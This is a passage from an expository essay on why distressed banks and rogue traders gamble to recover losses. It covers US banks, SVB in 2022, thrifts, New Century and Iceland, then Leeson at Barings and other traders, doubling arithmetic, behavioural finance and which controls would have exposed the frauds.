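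Supervisors may have made the distressed banks cautious. Ben-David and colleagues got similar results when they left out banks whose low capital had triggered formal restrictions, so those restrictions do not explain the caution. However, supervisors could order any bank to stop paying dividends, and they can put pressure on managers long before they issue an order. The study measures what distressed banks did under these pressures, so it cannot show what their owners would have done without them.

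### What an average can hide

The study covers commercial banks and leaves out thrifts, the industry that first made economists worry about gambling. Thrifts had more freedom to gamble, so a finding that commercial banks behaved cautiously in the same decade does not contradict the evidence about Texas thrifts.

Most of the distressed banks were also still solvent, at least on their books. Owners would take the property venture described earlier only if their equity and franchise value totaled less than 6.25. A bank with assets of 100, equity of 4.3 and franchise value of 2 is just above that threshold, so its owners would decline. The theory does not clearly predict that such a bank will gamble.

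Book equity can make a bank look healthier than it is. For banks with traded shares, Ben-David and colleagues also defined distress by the market value of equity. Equity ratios still tended to rise after distress, but the effect was no longer statistically significant. This measure classed a large fraction of the banks as distressed during the crisis, so it may have been too coarse to detect much.

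An average can also hide a minority of banks that gamble. If 90 of 100 equal-sized distressed banks cut their lending by 12 per cent, and the other ten tried to save themselves by expanding it by 20 per cent, lending would fall by an average of 8.8 per cent, almost exactly the actual figure for 1985–1994. Those ten could easily cost the deposit insurer more than the other 90. Ben-David and colleagues thought that some of the banks they studied had probably gambled.

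If so, the gamblers should be easiest to find among the banks that later failed. Most of those banks shrank even faster than the distressed banks that survived, which counts against gambling. But in the first decade they also paid higher deposit rates than the survivors. Correia, Luck and Verner (2025), in *Failing Banks*, similarly found in American records going back to 1863 that banks relied more and more on expensive funding from outside their core deposits as they approached failure. A bank needs such money whether it is gambling or losing its ordinary customers, so this evidence fits both explanations.

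Smaller studies have produced conflicting results. Ben-David and colleagues cite Koudstaal and van Wijnbergen, who found that American banks tended to make their assets riskier after their share prices slumped. They also cite Bidder, Krainer and Shapiro, who found that banks hit by losses when oil prices fell in 2014 reduced their debts.

### Silicon Valley Bank and the rate rises of 2022

When the Federal Reserve raised interest rates sharply in 2022 to fight inflation, banks faced a version of the thrifts' old problem, because the long-term bonds and loans they had acquired when rates were low lost much of their value. *Book Value Risk Management of Banks* (Granja, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) examines how banks responded.

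Sixty-two banks had published the duration of their assets, which is roughly the percentage by which the assets fall in value when interest rates rise by one percentage point. The average was 4.6, so a rise of two points would reduce the value of a bank's assets by about 9 per cent, or about $2 trillion across the industry.

A bank can protect itself with an interest-rate swap, a contract that gains value when rates rise and so offsets the loss on its bonds. Swaps covered only about 6 per cent of American bank assets at the end of 2021, and as rates rose, the banks in most danger reduced their protection. Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in March 2023, had hedged about 12 per cent of its securities at the end of 2021 but only 0.4 per cent a year later. Amit Seru, one of Granja's co-authors, adds that the duration of the bank's assets rose by almost two years over the same period. Each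 further percentage-point rise in interest rates would therefore cost the bank about an extra 2 per cent of its assets' value.

Selling a hedge at such a time can benefit a weak bank. Suppose its bonds have lost 10 and its swaps have gained 2. If it sells the swaps, it can report a profit of 2 now, and under some accounting rules it doesn't have to report the loss on the bonds. If rates then fall, the bonds recover and the bank keeps the whole gain. If rates keep rising, the deposit insurer may bear the loss.

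Granja and colleagues suggest that some vulnerable banks were gambling for resurrection, but they rightly call this speculation. A manager who only wanted a better quarterly profit, or who believed that rates had peaked, would have sold the same swaps. Silicon Valley Bank had also left 88 per cent of its securities unhedged before rates rose, so most of its exposure came from decisions it made before it was in trouble. If the bank sold its swaps at a fair price, the sale made its future more uncertain without obviously lowering its average return. That would be risk shifting, but not the wasteful bet that only a desperate owner would take.

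### Bonds that a bank says it will keep

Banks did far more to keep losses out of their accounts than to protect themselves against those losses. Accounting rules let a bank classify a bond as either available for sale or held to maturity. The bank records an available-for-sale bond at its market price, but it can record a held-to-maturity bond at roughly what it paid if it declares that it intends, and is able, to hold the bond until the borrower repays it.

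Suppose a bank has 92 in deposits and spends 100 on bonds, whose market price then falls to 85.

| | Available for sale | Held to maturity |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded value of bonds | 85 | 100 |
| Deposits | 92 | 92 |
| Recorded equity | −7 | 8 |

The second column makes some sense, because if the bank can wait, it will eventually get its money back. But until then the bonds pay the old, low interest rate, while the bank may have to offer depositors the new, higher one to keep them. If many depositors leave anyway, the bank has to sell the bonds for 85 and cannot repay everyone.

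During 2021 and 2022, banks moved nearly $1 trillion of securities from the first category to the second. Granja and colleagues estimate that this let them avoid recognising $175 billion of losses in the following quarters. By the end of 2022, banks held 45 per cent of their securities in the second category, up from about a third at the start of the year.

Banks with less capital, longer-dated securities and more uninsured deposits were more likely to reclassify securities. Over 10 per cent of banks that got more than half their funding from uninsured deposits did so, compared with only 1 per cent of those that got less than a fifth. The banks in the first group reclassified even though their depositors were the most likely to run and force a sale.

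Reclassifying a bond is not a gamble, because the bank still owns the same bond. The effect is more like that of the goodwill on thrifts' books in the 1980s. A bank that records no loss faces less pressure to raise capital or reduce its risk, and gains time to bet that rates will fall. So there is strong evidence from 2022 that weak banks hid losses, but much weaker evidence that they chose new risks in the hope of rescue.

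### A model in which weak banks play safe

Varraso (2025), in *Banks' Maturity Choices and the Transmission of Interest-Rate Risk*, gives a reason to expect distressed banks to be cautious instead. In the model, banks divide their money between a safe short-term asset and a long-term one that earns more on average but loses value when rates rise. The banks closest to default hold less of the long-term asset, even though the government insures part of their deposits, because a loss on it could cost them their franchise value.

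American bank data fit this prediction. Varraso measures a bank's exposure to rising interest rates by the gap between the maturities of its assets and its liabilities. Banks that funded more of their assets with deposits, and so had less of a cushion, tended to have smaller gaps. They also narrowed the gap more than other banks after an unexpected rise in rates. In a simulation of 2022 and 2023, bank equity fell 47 per cent further if banks could not rebalance in this way.

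This seems to contradict the story of Silicon Valley Bank, but the two studies define weakness differently. Granja and colleagues focus on banks with many uninsured depositors, while Varraso looks at the share of a bank's assets funded by deposits, insured or not. A maturity gap based on assets and liabilities would also not reflect the sale of a swap. Both studies could be right if the typical weak bank took less interest-rate risk while a few fragile ones took more.

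### Thrifts with and without shareholders

Any comparison of weak banks with strong ones may reflect other differences between them. Thrifts allow a closer comparison because mutual thrifts, which had no shareholders, operated under much the same rules as shareholder-owned thrifts and had the same deposit insurance.

Esty (1997), in *Organizational form and risk taking in the savings and loan industry*, found that between 1982 and 1988 profits varied more at thrifts owned by shareholders than at mutual thrifts. Thrifts that converted from mutual to stock ownership also tended to invest more in risky assets afterward. Comparing the same thrift before and after conversion rules out explanations such as its location or history, but the manager's existing plans could still explain the added risk, since a manager who already meant to expand into property had a good reason to convert and sell shares.

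*A case study of organizational form and risk shifting* (1997), also by Esty, follows two thrifts that were similar until 1983. One stayed mutual, while the other converted to stock ownership and only then adopted a riskier strategy, which eventually destroyed it. Its controlling shareholders had received substantial payouts before it failed, so the case looks partly like gambling and partly like looting.

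The same contrast appeared in the next property crash. Balla, Prescott and Rosenberger (2025), in *Organizational Form and Thrift Risk During the US Housing Boom and Bust*, studied about 1,160 small thrifts. Between 2007 and 2013, 11.5 per cent of those with shareholders failed, compared with 2.3 per cent of the mutuals. Differences in local economies and in the thrifts' condition at the end of 2006 did not explain the whole gap. Thrifts with more construction and land loans were more likely to fail, but concentrations in other types of loan did not predict failure. The shareholder-owned thrifts that failed had built up the largest holdings of construction and land loans during the boom.

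But these thrifts were in reasonable health when the boom began in 2001, so they had no reason to gamble for resurrection. Some of the gap may also come from unusual caution at the mutuals. Their managers have secure jobs to protect, because depositors rarely vote them out. Mutuals also tend to hold more capital because they have few ways to raise it in an emergency. The comparison shows that ownership affects how much risk a thrift takes, but not that distress makes the difference larger.

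### New Century and bets on its own survival

New Century was the second-largest subprime mortgage lender in the United States between 2004 and 2007. It sold most of its loans to investors but had begun keeping about a fifth of them. Many of the loans it kept had fixed rates, and it funded them with floating-rate debt. When the Federal Reserve raised rates in 2004, the company came under strain. *The Risk-Shifting Hypothesis* (Landier, Sraer and Thesmar, 2012) used the company's internal loan records to see how it reacted.

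Interest-only loans rose from 2 per cent of its new lending to 20 per cent during 2004. For the first two years, borrowers paid only interest. Their payments then jumped, and many needed to refinance. They could do so only if their house had risen in value, because they had not paid off any of the debt. If house prices fell, the loans would go bad together.

Landier and colleagues argue that this was the attraction. New Century already held so many mortgages that a fall in house prices would ruin it anyway. Suppose an ordinary loan earns 4 whatever happens, and an interest-only loan earns 10 if prices rise and loses 20 if they fall, with equal probability. The interest-only loan loses 5 on average. But the company fails if prices fall, whichever loan it makes, so its owners consider only what happens if prices rise, when the interest-only loan earns 10 and the ordinary loan earns 4. A lender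 in this position prefers bets that pay off when it would survive anyway, and in their model this preference can be strong even when bankruptcy is fairly unlikely.

The theory also predicts that New Century would lend more, and make more interest-only loans, in cities where house prices moved with those in its existing portfolio. It did both, whereas a lender trying to limit its losses would have spread its loans around. But the pattern may partly reflect habit, because a lender tends to keep lending where it already has business, and those cities carried the most weight in the measure of how closely prices moved with the portfolio.

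New Century also raised the share of profits it paid to shareholders from 6 per cent in 2003 to 95 per cent in early 2005. The former thrift regulator William Black (2015) objects that the company was a classic accounting fraud and that gambling is a discredited metaphor for what it did. High payouts are consistent with looting, but also with gambling by someone who expects to lose. The loan records are good evidence that New Century concentrated its risk on house prices, but they cannot show whether its managers believed the bet could pay off.

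### Iceland's last year of lending

Iceland's three large banks, Kaupthing, Landsbanki and Glitnir, collapsed within three days in October 2008. A parliamentary commission later had unlimited access to their records. *Gambling for resurrection in Iceland* (Baldursson and Portes, 2013) draws on the commission's report to argue that the banks might have survived if they had begun shrinking when markets froze in August 2007. Instead, they collected deposits abroad at high interest rates and lent more to their own shareholders.

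Glitnir's loans to its main owner (the Baugur group) and related companies rose from about 40 per cent of the bank's capital in September 2007 to 85 per cent the following March. At Kaupthing, lending to companies connected with a director of its largest shareholder rose by €1 billion in 2008, while other banks were trying to reduce what the same companies owed them. Kaupthing charged an interest rate well below what it would have had to pay to borrow in the market, so the loans were a poor investment even if the companies repaid.

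Kaupthing also propped up its own share price. From November 2007 it bought an average of 1.5 per cent of its shares on the stock exchange each month and sold almost none there, according to Baldursson and Portes. It sold them privately instead, often lending the buyer the money with only the shares as security. In September 2008 it announced that a Qatari investor had bought 5 per cent of the bank, without saying that it had financed the purchase or that the investor bore no risk. An Icelandic court later jailed four former top Kaupthing bankers over the deal.

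All this is close to the textbook case, but owners looting a bank also take money out through loans to themselves. Baugur had gained control of Glitnir only a few months before the lending rose, so it is hard to separate the effect of the crisis from that of the new owner. Baldursson and Portes considered whether the shareholders had enough wealth elsewhere not to mind the risk. They thought this unlikely for the final year, because the banks seemed to make up much of the owners' wealth, though their evidence for this was anecdotal.

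Iceland also weakens one of the arguments for trusting the American averages. Ben-David and colleagues thought it improbable that distressed banks were secretly adding risk, because they would have had to hide it from everyone who did business with them. The Icelandic banks hid their risk for a year. They passed the regulator's stress test in August 2008, and their combined capital ratio stayed above the minimum until the end, even when the loans that financed their own shares are subtracted. Baldursson and Portes had themselves published a report in November 2007 praising the banks' expansion abroad as a success, and later admitted that they had been wrong in important respects.

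### When gambling appears

Research on ordinary companies helps explain why some distressed firms gamble and others do not. Companies usually put off investing when the future is very uncertain. Eisdorfer (2008), in *Empirical Evidence of Risk Shifting in Financially Distressed Firms*, found that distressed companies invested more when volatility was high, using 40 years of data. Their investments also created less value at such times, which suggests that the bets were poor as well as risky.

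Gilje (2016), in *Do Firms Engage in Risk-Shifting?*, used changes in debt burdens outside the firms' control and found instead that firms reduced the risk of their investments as they approached distress. They reduced it most when they had short-term debt, bank loans and strict loan conditions, all of which let a lender step in early.

*In the Path of the Storm* (Aretz, Banerjee and Pryshchepa, 2019), a study of industrial firms that a hurricane had pushed closer to default, suggests how both results could be right. Moderately distressed firms invested in riskier, less valuable lines of business, and an unusually large number of them then failed. Highly distressed firms had the strongest motive to gamble but did not, because they had broken the conditions of their loans and their creditors had taken control.

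Insured depositors never take control in this way, so at a bank it is mainly the supervisor and any uninsured lenders who must do so. Gambling is therefore most likely where supervisors are slow or misinformed and the bank can still attract new money, as was the case for thrifts in the 1980s and the Icelandic banks in 2008. A bank that is losing deposits can keep its existing risks but has little cash to take new ones.

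Who makes the decisions also matters. The clearest cases of gambling involve controlling shareholders, who would receive most of the gains and could often take money out of the bank in the meantime. Yet Ben-David and colleagues found little difference between distressed banks with traded shares and those without, so concentrated ownership alone is not enough to make a distressed bank gamble.

Solvency probably matters most, because it determines whether caution can work. A bank with assets of 100 and equity of 4 can raise its equity ratio from 4 to 5 per cent by selling 20 of its loans at book value and repaying depositors with the cash. If its equity is minus 5 instead, the same sale increases its deficit from 5 to 6.25 per cent of its assets. Shrinking can help the solvent bank survive, and evidence from Italy suggests that it can work well. Ben-David and colleagues cite research by Bonaccorsi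 di Patti and Kashyap on banks there whose profits had dropped sharply. About a third recovered, and those were the banks that had cut credit to their riskiest borrowers.

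## Rogue traders and the doubling of hidden losses

A trader who has hidden a loss from an employer cannot recover as a weak but solvent bank can, by shrinking and waiting for profits to rebuild its equity. Closing the losing position stops the loss from growing, but somebody may still find it. Several traders have instead tried to win the money back with larger and larger bets.

### The arithmetic of doubling

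Suppose a bettor stakes 1 on a fair coin, doubles the stake after every loss, and stops at the first win. The stakes are 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, so a win at any point recovers all earlier losses and leaves the bettor 1 ahead. Covering ten rounds takes 1,023 in total. With that much money, the bettor has a 99.9 per cent chance of winning 1 and a 1 in 1,024 chance of losing all ten rounds and the full 1,023.

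The average result is zero, as it would be for a single toss. Doubling changes only the pattern of wins and losses. If the bettor wins only 49 per cent of tosses, they still come out ahead in more than 99.8 per cent of attempts, but lose an average of 0.22 per attempt.

Of 100 traders who did this once every working day, about 78 would get through a year of 250 days without a disaster. They would show a profit every day, and a manager who judged by results would promote them. Brown and Steenbeek, in *Doubling*, a study of the trades that ruined Barings, point out that the record looks like skill until the disaster comes. By then the trader may have become too important for the firm or the market to lose.

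Most of the loss builds up in the last few bets. The last of the ten bets accounts for half of the 1,023, and the last two for three-quarters. A richer employer can cover more rounds, which makes ruin less likely but the loss larger. With money for twenty rounds, the chance of ruin falls to about one in a million, and the loss rises to just over a million.

Selling options can produce a similar record without any doubling. A put option is a right to sell at a fixed price, and a call option is a right to buy at one. The seller of either collects a fee, called the premium, and has to pay out if the price moves far enough. Suppose a trader sells a put and a call on a share index, both with a fixed price of 19,500, for a total premium of 700 points. This combination is called a straddle. If the index ends at 19,500, the trader keeps all 700 points. If it ends at 19,000, the put costs the trader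 500, leaving a profit of 200. If it ends at 17,950, the put costs 1,550 and the trader loses 850.

A trader who sells straddles every month reports steady profits while the market is calm. This leaves the employer in much the same position as the deposit insurer in Merton's analysis, although the employer does receive a premium.

### Leeson's secret account

Nick Leeson ran Barings Futures Singapore, a small subsidiary of a London merchant bank more than 230 years old. The official British inquiry, the Board of Banking Supervision's *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995), came out that July, less than five months after the collapse. Leeson declined to cooperate, and the finance minister, Kenneth Clarke, acknowledged in Parliament that the inquiry could not determine Leeson's motives (Hansard, 1995). Accounts of what he was thinking therefore rely heavily on his own memoir.

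Leeson traded futures, contracts that fix today the price of a purchase or sale on a later date. Futures on the Nikkei 225, the main Tokyo share index, traded in both Osaka and Singapore. Besides carrying out clients' orders, he was allowed to arbitrage between the two exchanges, buying on whichever was cheaper and selling the same amount on the other. Each purchase offset a sale, so the bank should have gained or lost very little when the Nikkei moved.

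On 3 July 1992, two days after the subsidiary began trading, Leeson opened account 88888. The firm's system labelled it an error account, where staff could hold mistaken trades until they sorted them out. In his memoir, Leeson says he used it to protect inexperienced staff from punishment, beginning with a clerk who had sold futures for a client instead of buying them. That mistake cost about £20,000.

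Brown and Steenbeek, citing an official investigation in Singapore, give two reasons to doubt that this was the account's only purpose. The account recorded many trades in its first month, and around 8 July Leeson had the software changed to leave the account out of the firm's reports on its market activity. By the end of September, the account had lost S$8.8 million, according to the National Library Board Singapore's *Collapse of Barings*.

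In the spring of 1993 Leeson was hiding a loss of about £6 million and kept adding to his position. The market rose in July, and the account moved into profit. He wrote that he never expected to go through such tension again, but the following Monday he was using account 88888 again. Brown and Steenbeek report that until October 1993 he always recovered his losses. Most people who try doubling would also recover their losses at first, which would teach them that nobody notices and that holding on to a losing position works.

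Leeson also used the account to make his official trading look good. On 23 January 1995, for example, he moved 3,000 Nikkei contracts between account 88888 and a Barings arbitrage account at the market price of 17,810. He then had his staff record the price as 18,815, as if account 88888 had overpaid. This gave the arbitrage account a profit of ¥1.5 billion and the secret account an equal loss. *Not Just One Man*, a case study of the collapse, takes these figures from the inquiry.

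| £ million | Reported profit | Actual result | Total hidden loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 8.8 | −21 | 23 |
| 1994 | 28.5 | −185 | 208 |
| January and February 1995 | 18.6 | −619 | 827 |

### Finding the cash

A failing bank can leave a bad loan in its accounts at the old value for years. Futures losses are harder to hide because the exchange requires a trader to put down a cash deposit, known as margin, and top it up as the position loses money. Leeson therefore had to find cash to cover the losses he was hiding.

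One method was to make the position look smaller. In an example from the Singapore investigation, account 88888 has bought 27,000 contracts and a client has sold 30,000, so the exchange demands margin on all 57,000. If Leeson's staff record a fictitious sale of 26,000 contracts from account 88888 to the client, the exchange demands margin on only 5,000. They reverse the sale when the market opens the next morning.

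Leeson also sold options, on a large scale from January 1994. *Not Just One Man* counts more than 37,000 straddles over fourteen months. Leeson presented the premiums as a way of covering his losses, but the Singapore inspectors found that the exchange demanded about as much extra margin as the options brought in. The premiums could pay for only part of his other trading.

Most of the money came from other Barings offices. Leeson correctly told London that arbitrage required large volumes, with separate deposits at both exchanges. He also claimed that Singapore demanded payments during the trading day before clients could send the money. London and Tokyo had provided $354 million by the end of 1994. In the next two months they sent another $835 million, more than the whole group's reported capital of about $615 million.

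Many of his requests were for round sums, split equally between clients' trades and the bank's own. The group treasurer noticed this and thought it too much of a coincidence, but blamed poor bookkeeping. Managers in London generally believed they were lending to clients. Clarke told Parliament that these managers had not asked why the bank was apparently lending clients more than £300 million against only about £31 million of collateral.

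### From the Kobe earthquake to the collapse

Leeson's straddles would pay off only if the Nikkei stayed roughly between 19,000 and 20,000. On 17 January 1995, the day an earthquake struck Kobe, the index stood at 19,350. It ended the week at 18,950 and fell another 1,000 points the following Monday.

According to *Not Just One Man*, account 88888 had no net position in Nikkei futures before the earthquake. Leeson bought 10,814 contracts on 20 January, held 27,158 a week later, and held 60,846 by 22 February. At that size, every 100-point fall in the index cost about ¥3 billion, or roughly $30 million.

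A trader who wanted to protect the bank from losses on its options would have sold futures, a position that gains when the market falls. Leeson bought futures instead, so the bank lost money on both the options and the futures when the market fell. He may have thought the market had overreacted to the earthquake, or hoped that his own buying would push the index back up.

The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995) notes that at one point in early February Leeson had recovered all his losses since the start of the year. That would have brought the hidden total back to about £208 million. Barings had capital of around £350 million, so it might have survived if he had stopped there. The Independent reported that the Singapore inspectors calculated the losses at the end of January to be only a quarter of the eventual total, and thought Barings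 could probably have averted collapse by acting before February.

All of Nick Leeson's markets turned against him in the last two weeks of February. *Instead of biting the bullet and accepting the loss, Nick Leeson doubled* (Davis, 1995) draws on the inquiry to report losses of £547 million in the last three weeks, including £278 million in five days. Closing the remaining positions brought the total to £927 million.

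Brown and Steenbeek tested whether Leeson was doubling. If one large trader was doubling, trading in Singapore should have risen on the day after the trader's positions lost money, but not after they gained. Trading in Nikkei futures followed this pattern between November 1994 and the collapse, but not in the previous four months, and the pattern was weaker after Leeson left. Trading in Japanese government bond futures, where he also had a huge position, did not show the pattern.

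Brown and Steenbeek had a record of Leeson's positions for his last month. The positions grew as his losses mounted, and he sold contracts, in modest amounts, only when he was ahead. The sales are more persuasive evidence than the growth, because any two totals that rise over the same few weeks tend to look related. Leeson did not double mechanically after every loss. His Nikkei position grew to a little over twice its size between 27 January and 22 February, so "doubling" describes the direction of his trading better than its exact steps.

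In mid-February, a settlements clerk sent from London calculated that ¥14 billion was missing from the Singapore office. Leeson kept postponing a meeting with the clerk. He finally attended on 23 February, but left almost immediately and fled the country. That night, colleagues searching the office's records identified account 88888 within about 90 minutes.

### Other traders who hid their positions

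Leeson is the best-known rogue trader, but others have lost more money or hidden it for longer.

| Trader and employer | Loss | Period | How he hid it | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nick Leeson, Barings | £827 million, before closing costs | 1992–95 | Secret account and fake trades | A clerk could not account for the cash |
| Toshihide Iguchi, Daiwa | $1.1 billion | About 12 years, to 1995 | Sold bonds but left them in the bank's records | He confessed in a letter |
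| Jérôme Kerviel, Société Générale | €4.9 billion | 2005–08 | Fake offsetting trades and forged emails | A supposed trading partner did not recognise the trades |
| Kweku Adoboli, UBS | $2.3 billion | 2008–11 | Fake offsetting trades with late settlement dates | He confessed after accounting staff asked questions |
| Travis Klein, Macquarie | $57.8 million | 2020–22 | Fake trades with constantly postponed clearing dates | A routine report showed a breached limit |

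Iguchi traded American government bonds in New York and also controlled the records of bonds that Daiwa held in custody. When he lost money, he sold some of those bonds and left the sales out of the records. The sales supplied the cash, so unlike Leeson, he did not need ever larger payments from head office. This probably helps explain how he lasted twelve years.

Kerviel fits the story of a gambler chasing losses less well, because ambition explains his last bets at least as well as desperation does. eWeek's *Report Suggests Société Générale Bank Controls Subverted* (2008) dates his first unauthorised trades to as early as 2005. Société Générale's internal inspection report, *Mission Green* (2008), found that his official earnings were very low compared with his real ones. At the end of 2007 he was hiding a profit of about €1.4 billion, because reporting it would have revealed how much he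 was risking. He then lost more than €6 billion in January 2008, including the losses from closing his positions. The bank had paid him a €60,000 bonus for 2006, according to International Business Times' *SocGen controls lacked depth*, and he asked for €600,000 for 2007.

Klein's loss was by far the smallest, but Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) recorded how it began in unusual detail. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) to Klein explains that in June 2020, after his losses grew, his supervisors told him to reduce the risk in his freight trades and to take no new risks for two weeks. He thought there were too few buyers and sellers to reduce the risk within days, though he later accepted that he could have done it within weeks. He felt he could not disappoint his supervisors, so he recorded fake trades that made the risk appear to have fallen.

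Klein expected the deception to last a day, but it lasted 20 months and involved 426 fake trades. Macquarie's rule was a sensible way to limit losses, but it gave him a reason to lie, much as the threat of losing office leads the head of state in Downs and Rocke's model to prolong a war. The notice shows that he hid his losses, but it doesn't show that he kept raising his bets to recover them.

### What a larger loss costs the trader

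Reporting the clerk's £20,000 mistake would probably have done Leeson little harm, but hiding it put his career and freedom at stake.

Suppose a trader is hiding a loss of 50 million and expects the employer to discover it tomorrow. The personal cost, in lost career and freedom, is 10 on some scale. If the loss were 100 million, it would be 11, because the sentence might be slightly longer. The trader can place one more bet today that will either win or lose 50 million. A win removes the hidden loss and, the trader hopes, the personal cost. The trader prefers to bet if

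11(1 − p) < 10,

where p is the chance of winning. Any chance better than one in eleven is enough. With a 10 per cent chance, the bet costs the employer 40 million on average, yet the trader still wants to make it. If the personal cost doubled along with the loss, from 10 to 20, the trader would need better than even odds.

Actual punishments do not rise in proportion to losses. A Singapore court sentenced Leeson to six and a half years for deceiving the auditors and cheating the exchange. Iguchi received four years in the United States and Adoboli seven in Britain. Kerviel lost the most but received the shortest term to serve, three years, with two more suspended. The comparison is loose because these courts applied different laws, but no trader could have expected a loss ten times larger to bring a sentence ten times longer.

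Fines are limited by what a trader can pay. To set Klein's fine, the FCA started with 40 per cent, the highest of its five levels, of the £288,203 he had earned during the period. A reduction for cooperation brought the fine to about £103,700, less than a four-hundredth of Macquarie's loss. The FCA then waived it because any payment would have caused him serious hardship, though it banned him from regulated financial work.

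### Why people chase losses

The payoffs give a trader a reason to gamble, but people also chase losses when the money is their own. In *Prospect Theory* (1979), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked 95 people to choose between a certain loss of 3,000 and an 80 per cent chance of losing 4,000. The gamble loses more on average (3,200), but 92 per cent chose it. When the same amounts were gains, 80 per cent took the certain 3,000.

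Their explanation was that people judge an outcome by how far it lies above or below a reference point, and that each further unit of loss hurts less than the one before. A trader whose reference point is still zero will care a lot about getting back to it and relatively little about losing more. Leeson described something like this in an extract from his memoir, which The Independent published as *How account 88888 sank Britain's oldest bank*. Losses of £60,000 had terrified him at first, but he grew numb as they reached the millions.

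Kahneman and Tversky studied hypothetical choices, but Joshua Coval and Tyler Shumway studied real ones in *Do Behavioral Biases Affect Prices?* (2005), using the records of Treasury bond futures traders at the Chicago Board of Trade who traded for their own accounts. Traders who had lost money in the morning were about 16 per cent more likely to take above-average risk in the afternoon than those who had made money. The traders with morning losses also bought at higher prices and sold at lower prices than the previous ones, so trying to recover their losses cost them money.

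These traders bore their own losses, so gambling with an employer's money cannot explain what they did. But the effect was moderate, and most of them did not bet everything after a bad morning. Something more than a common bias must explain why Leeson went further.

Earlier experiments had disagreed about whether people take more or less risk after losing. The answer may depend on whether the loss feels final. In *The Realization Effect* (2016), Alex Imas let participants bet up to $2 in each of four rounds, with a one-in-six chance of getting back seven times their stake. After three rounds, some participants had to hand over the money they had lost, while others carried on without paying. Those who had paid then took less risk, and those whose losses were still on paper took more.

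A hidden account keeps a loss on paper in this sense. Leeson's losses cost Barings real cash, but nobody made him close the account and accept the result. The finding suggests that forcing traders to settle their losses regularly would reduce the urge to chase them. However, Christoph Merkle, Jan Müller-Dethard and Martin Weber later repeated the experiment and found the effect only for bets with a small chance of a large win. Doubling instead offers a large chance of a small win, so the finding may not apply to it.

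### What the controls would have shown

Barings let Leeson run both the trading and the office that recorded and paid for the trades. In August 1994 its internal auditors recommended that he give up four duties, including signing cheques and approving reconciliations with the exchange, but he kept all four. An independent head of settlements would have seen account 88888 and the large trades that appeared just before the market closed and vanished the next morning.

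Separating trading from checking is not enough if the checkers rely on the trader for answers. At Macquarie, a separate department compared the bank's records with the exchange's every evening. When one of Klein's fake trades had no match, the department's staff asked him about it, and he cancelled the trade or gave an excuse. One of them mentioned that a trade with a future clearing date would not show up as a mismatch. Klein then began giving his fake trades future clearing dates and moving the dates forward.

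Independent confirmation means asking the other party to a trade directly. In January 1995 Barings's outside auditors noticed a gap of ¥7.8 billion, about $83 million, in the Singapore accounts. Leeson claimed that an American broker, Spear, Leeds & Kellogg, owed the money. He forged a confirmation and faxed it from home, so the page was headed "Nick and Lisa", his and his wife's names. A single telephone call to the broker would have shown that the debt did not exist, but when a manager in London offered to contact the firm, her colleagues told her not to.

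The same check would have worked in other cases. Kerviel used forged emails on seven occasions, and the bank discovered that his trades were fake when it asked a supposed trading partner about them. Klein supplied the market prices that Macquarie used to value his positions, and the FCA found that he had falsified at least 46 of 73 broker quotes. Macquarie could have got the quotes directly from the brokers. Daiwa could have compared the list of bonds with the bonds themselves.

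Compulsory leave works because this kind of deception needs constant attention. Klein had to keep postponing the clearing dates of his fake trades. If a colleague had run his book for two weeks, the next clearing date would have produced an unexplained mismatch. The bank would also have had to block his access to its systems, because he worked from home for much of the period. Kerviel took only four days off in 2007. After the Daiwa case, the Federal Reserve advised banks to keep employees in sensitive jobs away from work for at least two consecutive weeks a year.

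Questioning Leeson's requests for cash would probably have exposed him soonest, because London did not have to trust him to do it. London could have applied the exchange's margin formula to the positions he reported and found that he was asking for far too much. It could also have compared the money it sent on clients' behalf with what clients repaid. By 24 February 1995, the bank had sent Singapore $540 million for clients and recovered only $50 million. Questioning cash requests would have been less useful at Daiwa, where Iguchi raised cash by selling bonds.

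Larger banks had many more controls than Barings, and these failed in less obvious ways. A second FCA *Final Notice* (2024), addressed to Macquarie, explains that staff had to investigate backdated trades only if they changed profit by more than $50,000. Klein learned the figure and used pairs of fake trades to stay below it. He was responsible for 70 per cent of his desk's cancelled, amended and backdated trades between June 2020 and December 2021, but supervisors received them in a weekly spreadsheet thousands of lines long. Macquarie had known about some of the weaknesses before the fake trades began. The FCA fined it £13 million.

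Société Générale's inspectors concluded that its control staff had generally followed their procedures but still missed the fraud. According to *Reports highlight SG weaknesses*, the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers found that the bank had not given those staff enough resources to keep up with its traders.

### Whether "rogue" excuses the managers

The phrase "rogue trader" presents the employer as a victim. Critics object that managers often enjoy the profits and avoid asking where they come from.

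Barings's managers benefited from profits that did not exist. The division that included Leeson's trading reported five times its planned profit for 1994, and his superiors proposed a $720,000 bonus for him. The group's draft accounts showed a profit of £102 million and set aside the same amount for staff bonuses. Peter Baring, the chairman, concluded that it was "not actually terribly difficult to make money in the securities business".

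He should have been suspicious, because buying on one exchange and selling on another is a simple trade with little risk, and richer competitors could have copied it until the profits disappeared. Andrew Tuckey, the deputy chairman, told the inquiry that managers had discussed in very general terms whether somebody else could do the same. They did not pursue the question.

*‘The Old Lady and the Alchemist’ or ‘The Collapse of Barings’* accuses the official inquiry of passing the blame to Leeson and a single manager at the Bank of England. The criticism is unfair as regards Barings, because the inquiry described a virtually total failure of Barings' controls and said that a number of individuals had not done their jobs properly. It is more justified as regards the Bank of England, whose governor chaired the board that conducted the inquiry.

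A more serious charge, which Brown and Steenbeek mention as a suggestion, is that the managers knew and may have let Leeson expand his bets as their only chance of avoiding disaster. Three days before he fled, the head of Barings's investment bank told its risk committee to let his positions run until March instead of reducing them. But a manager who believed that the positions offset each other could have given the same instruction. Leeson also went to great trouble to falsify his reports to London, which would have been pointless if the managers there already knew.

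The evidence that managers chose not to look is much stronger. The Singapore inspectors thought key people had been either grossly negligent or wilfully blind. Such managers have a milder version of the trader's payoff, because they share the bonuses while the profits last and the shareholders bear most of the loss if the profits turn out to be false.

Whether others at Société Générale knew about Kerviel's trading remains disputed. He insisted from the start that his superiors knew, and they denied it, as Mediapart reports. The bank's inspectors also suspected that a trading assistant had registered almost 15 per cent of his fake trades, but they could not question the assistant because of the criminal investigation, according to the Mail & Guardian's *SocGen rogue trader may have had accomplice* (2008).

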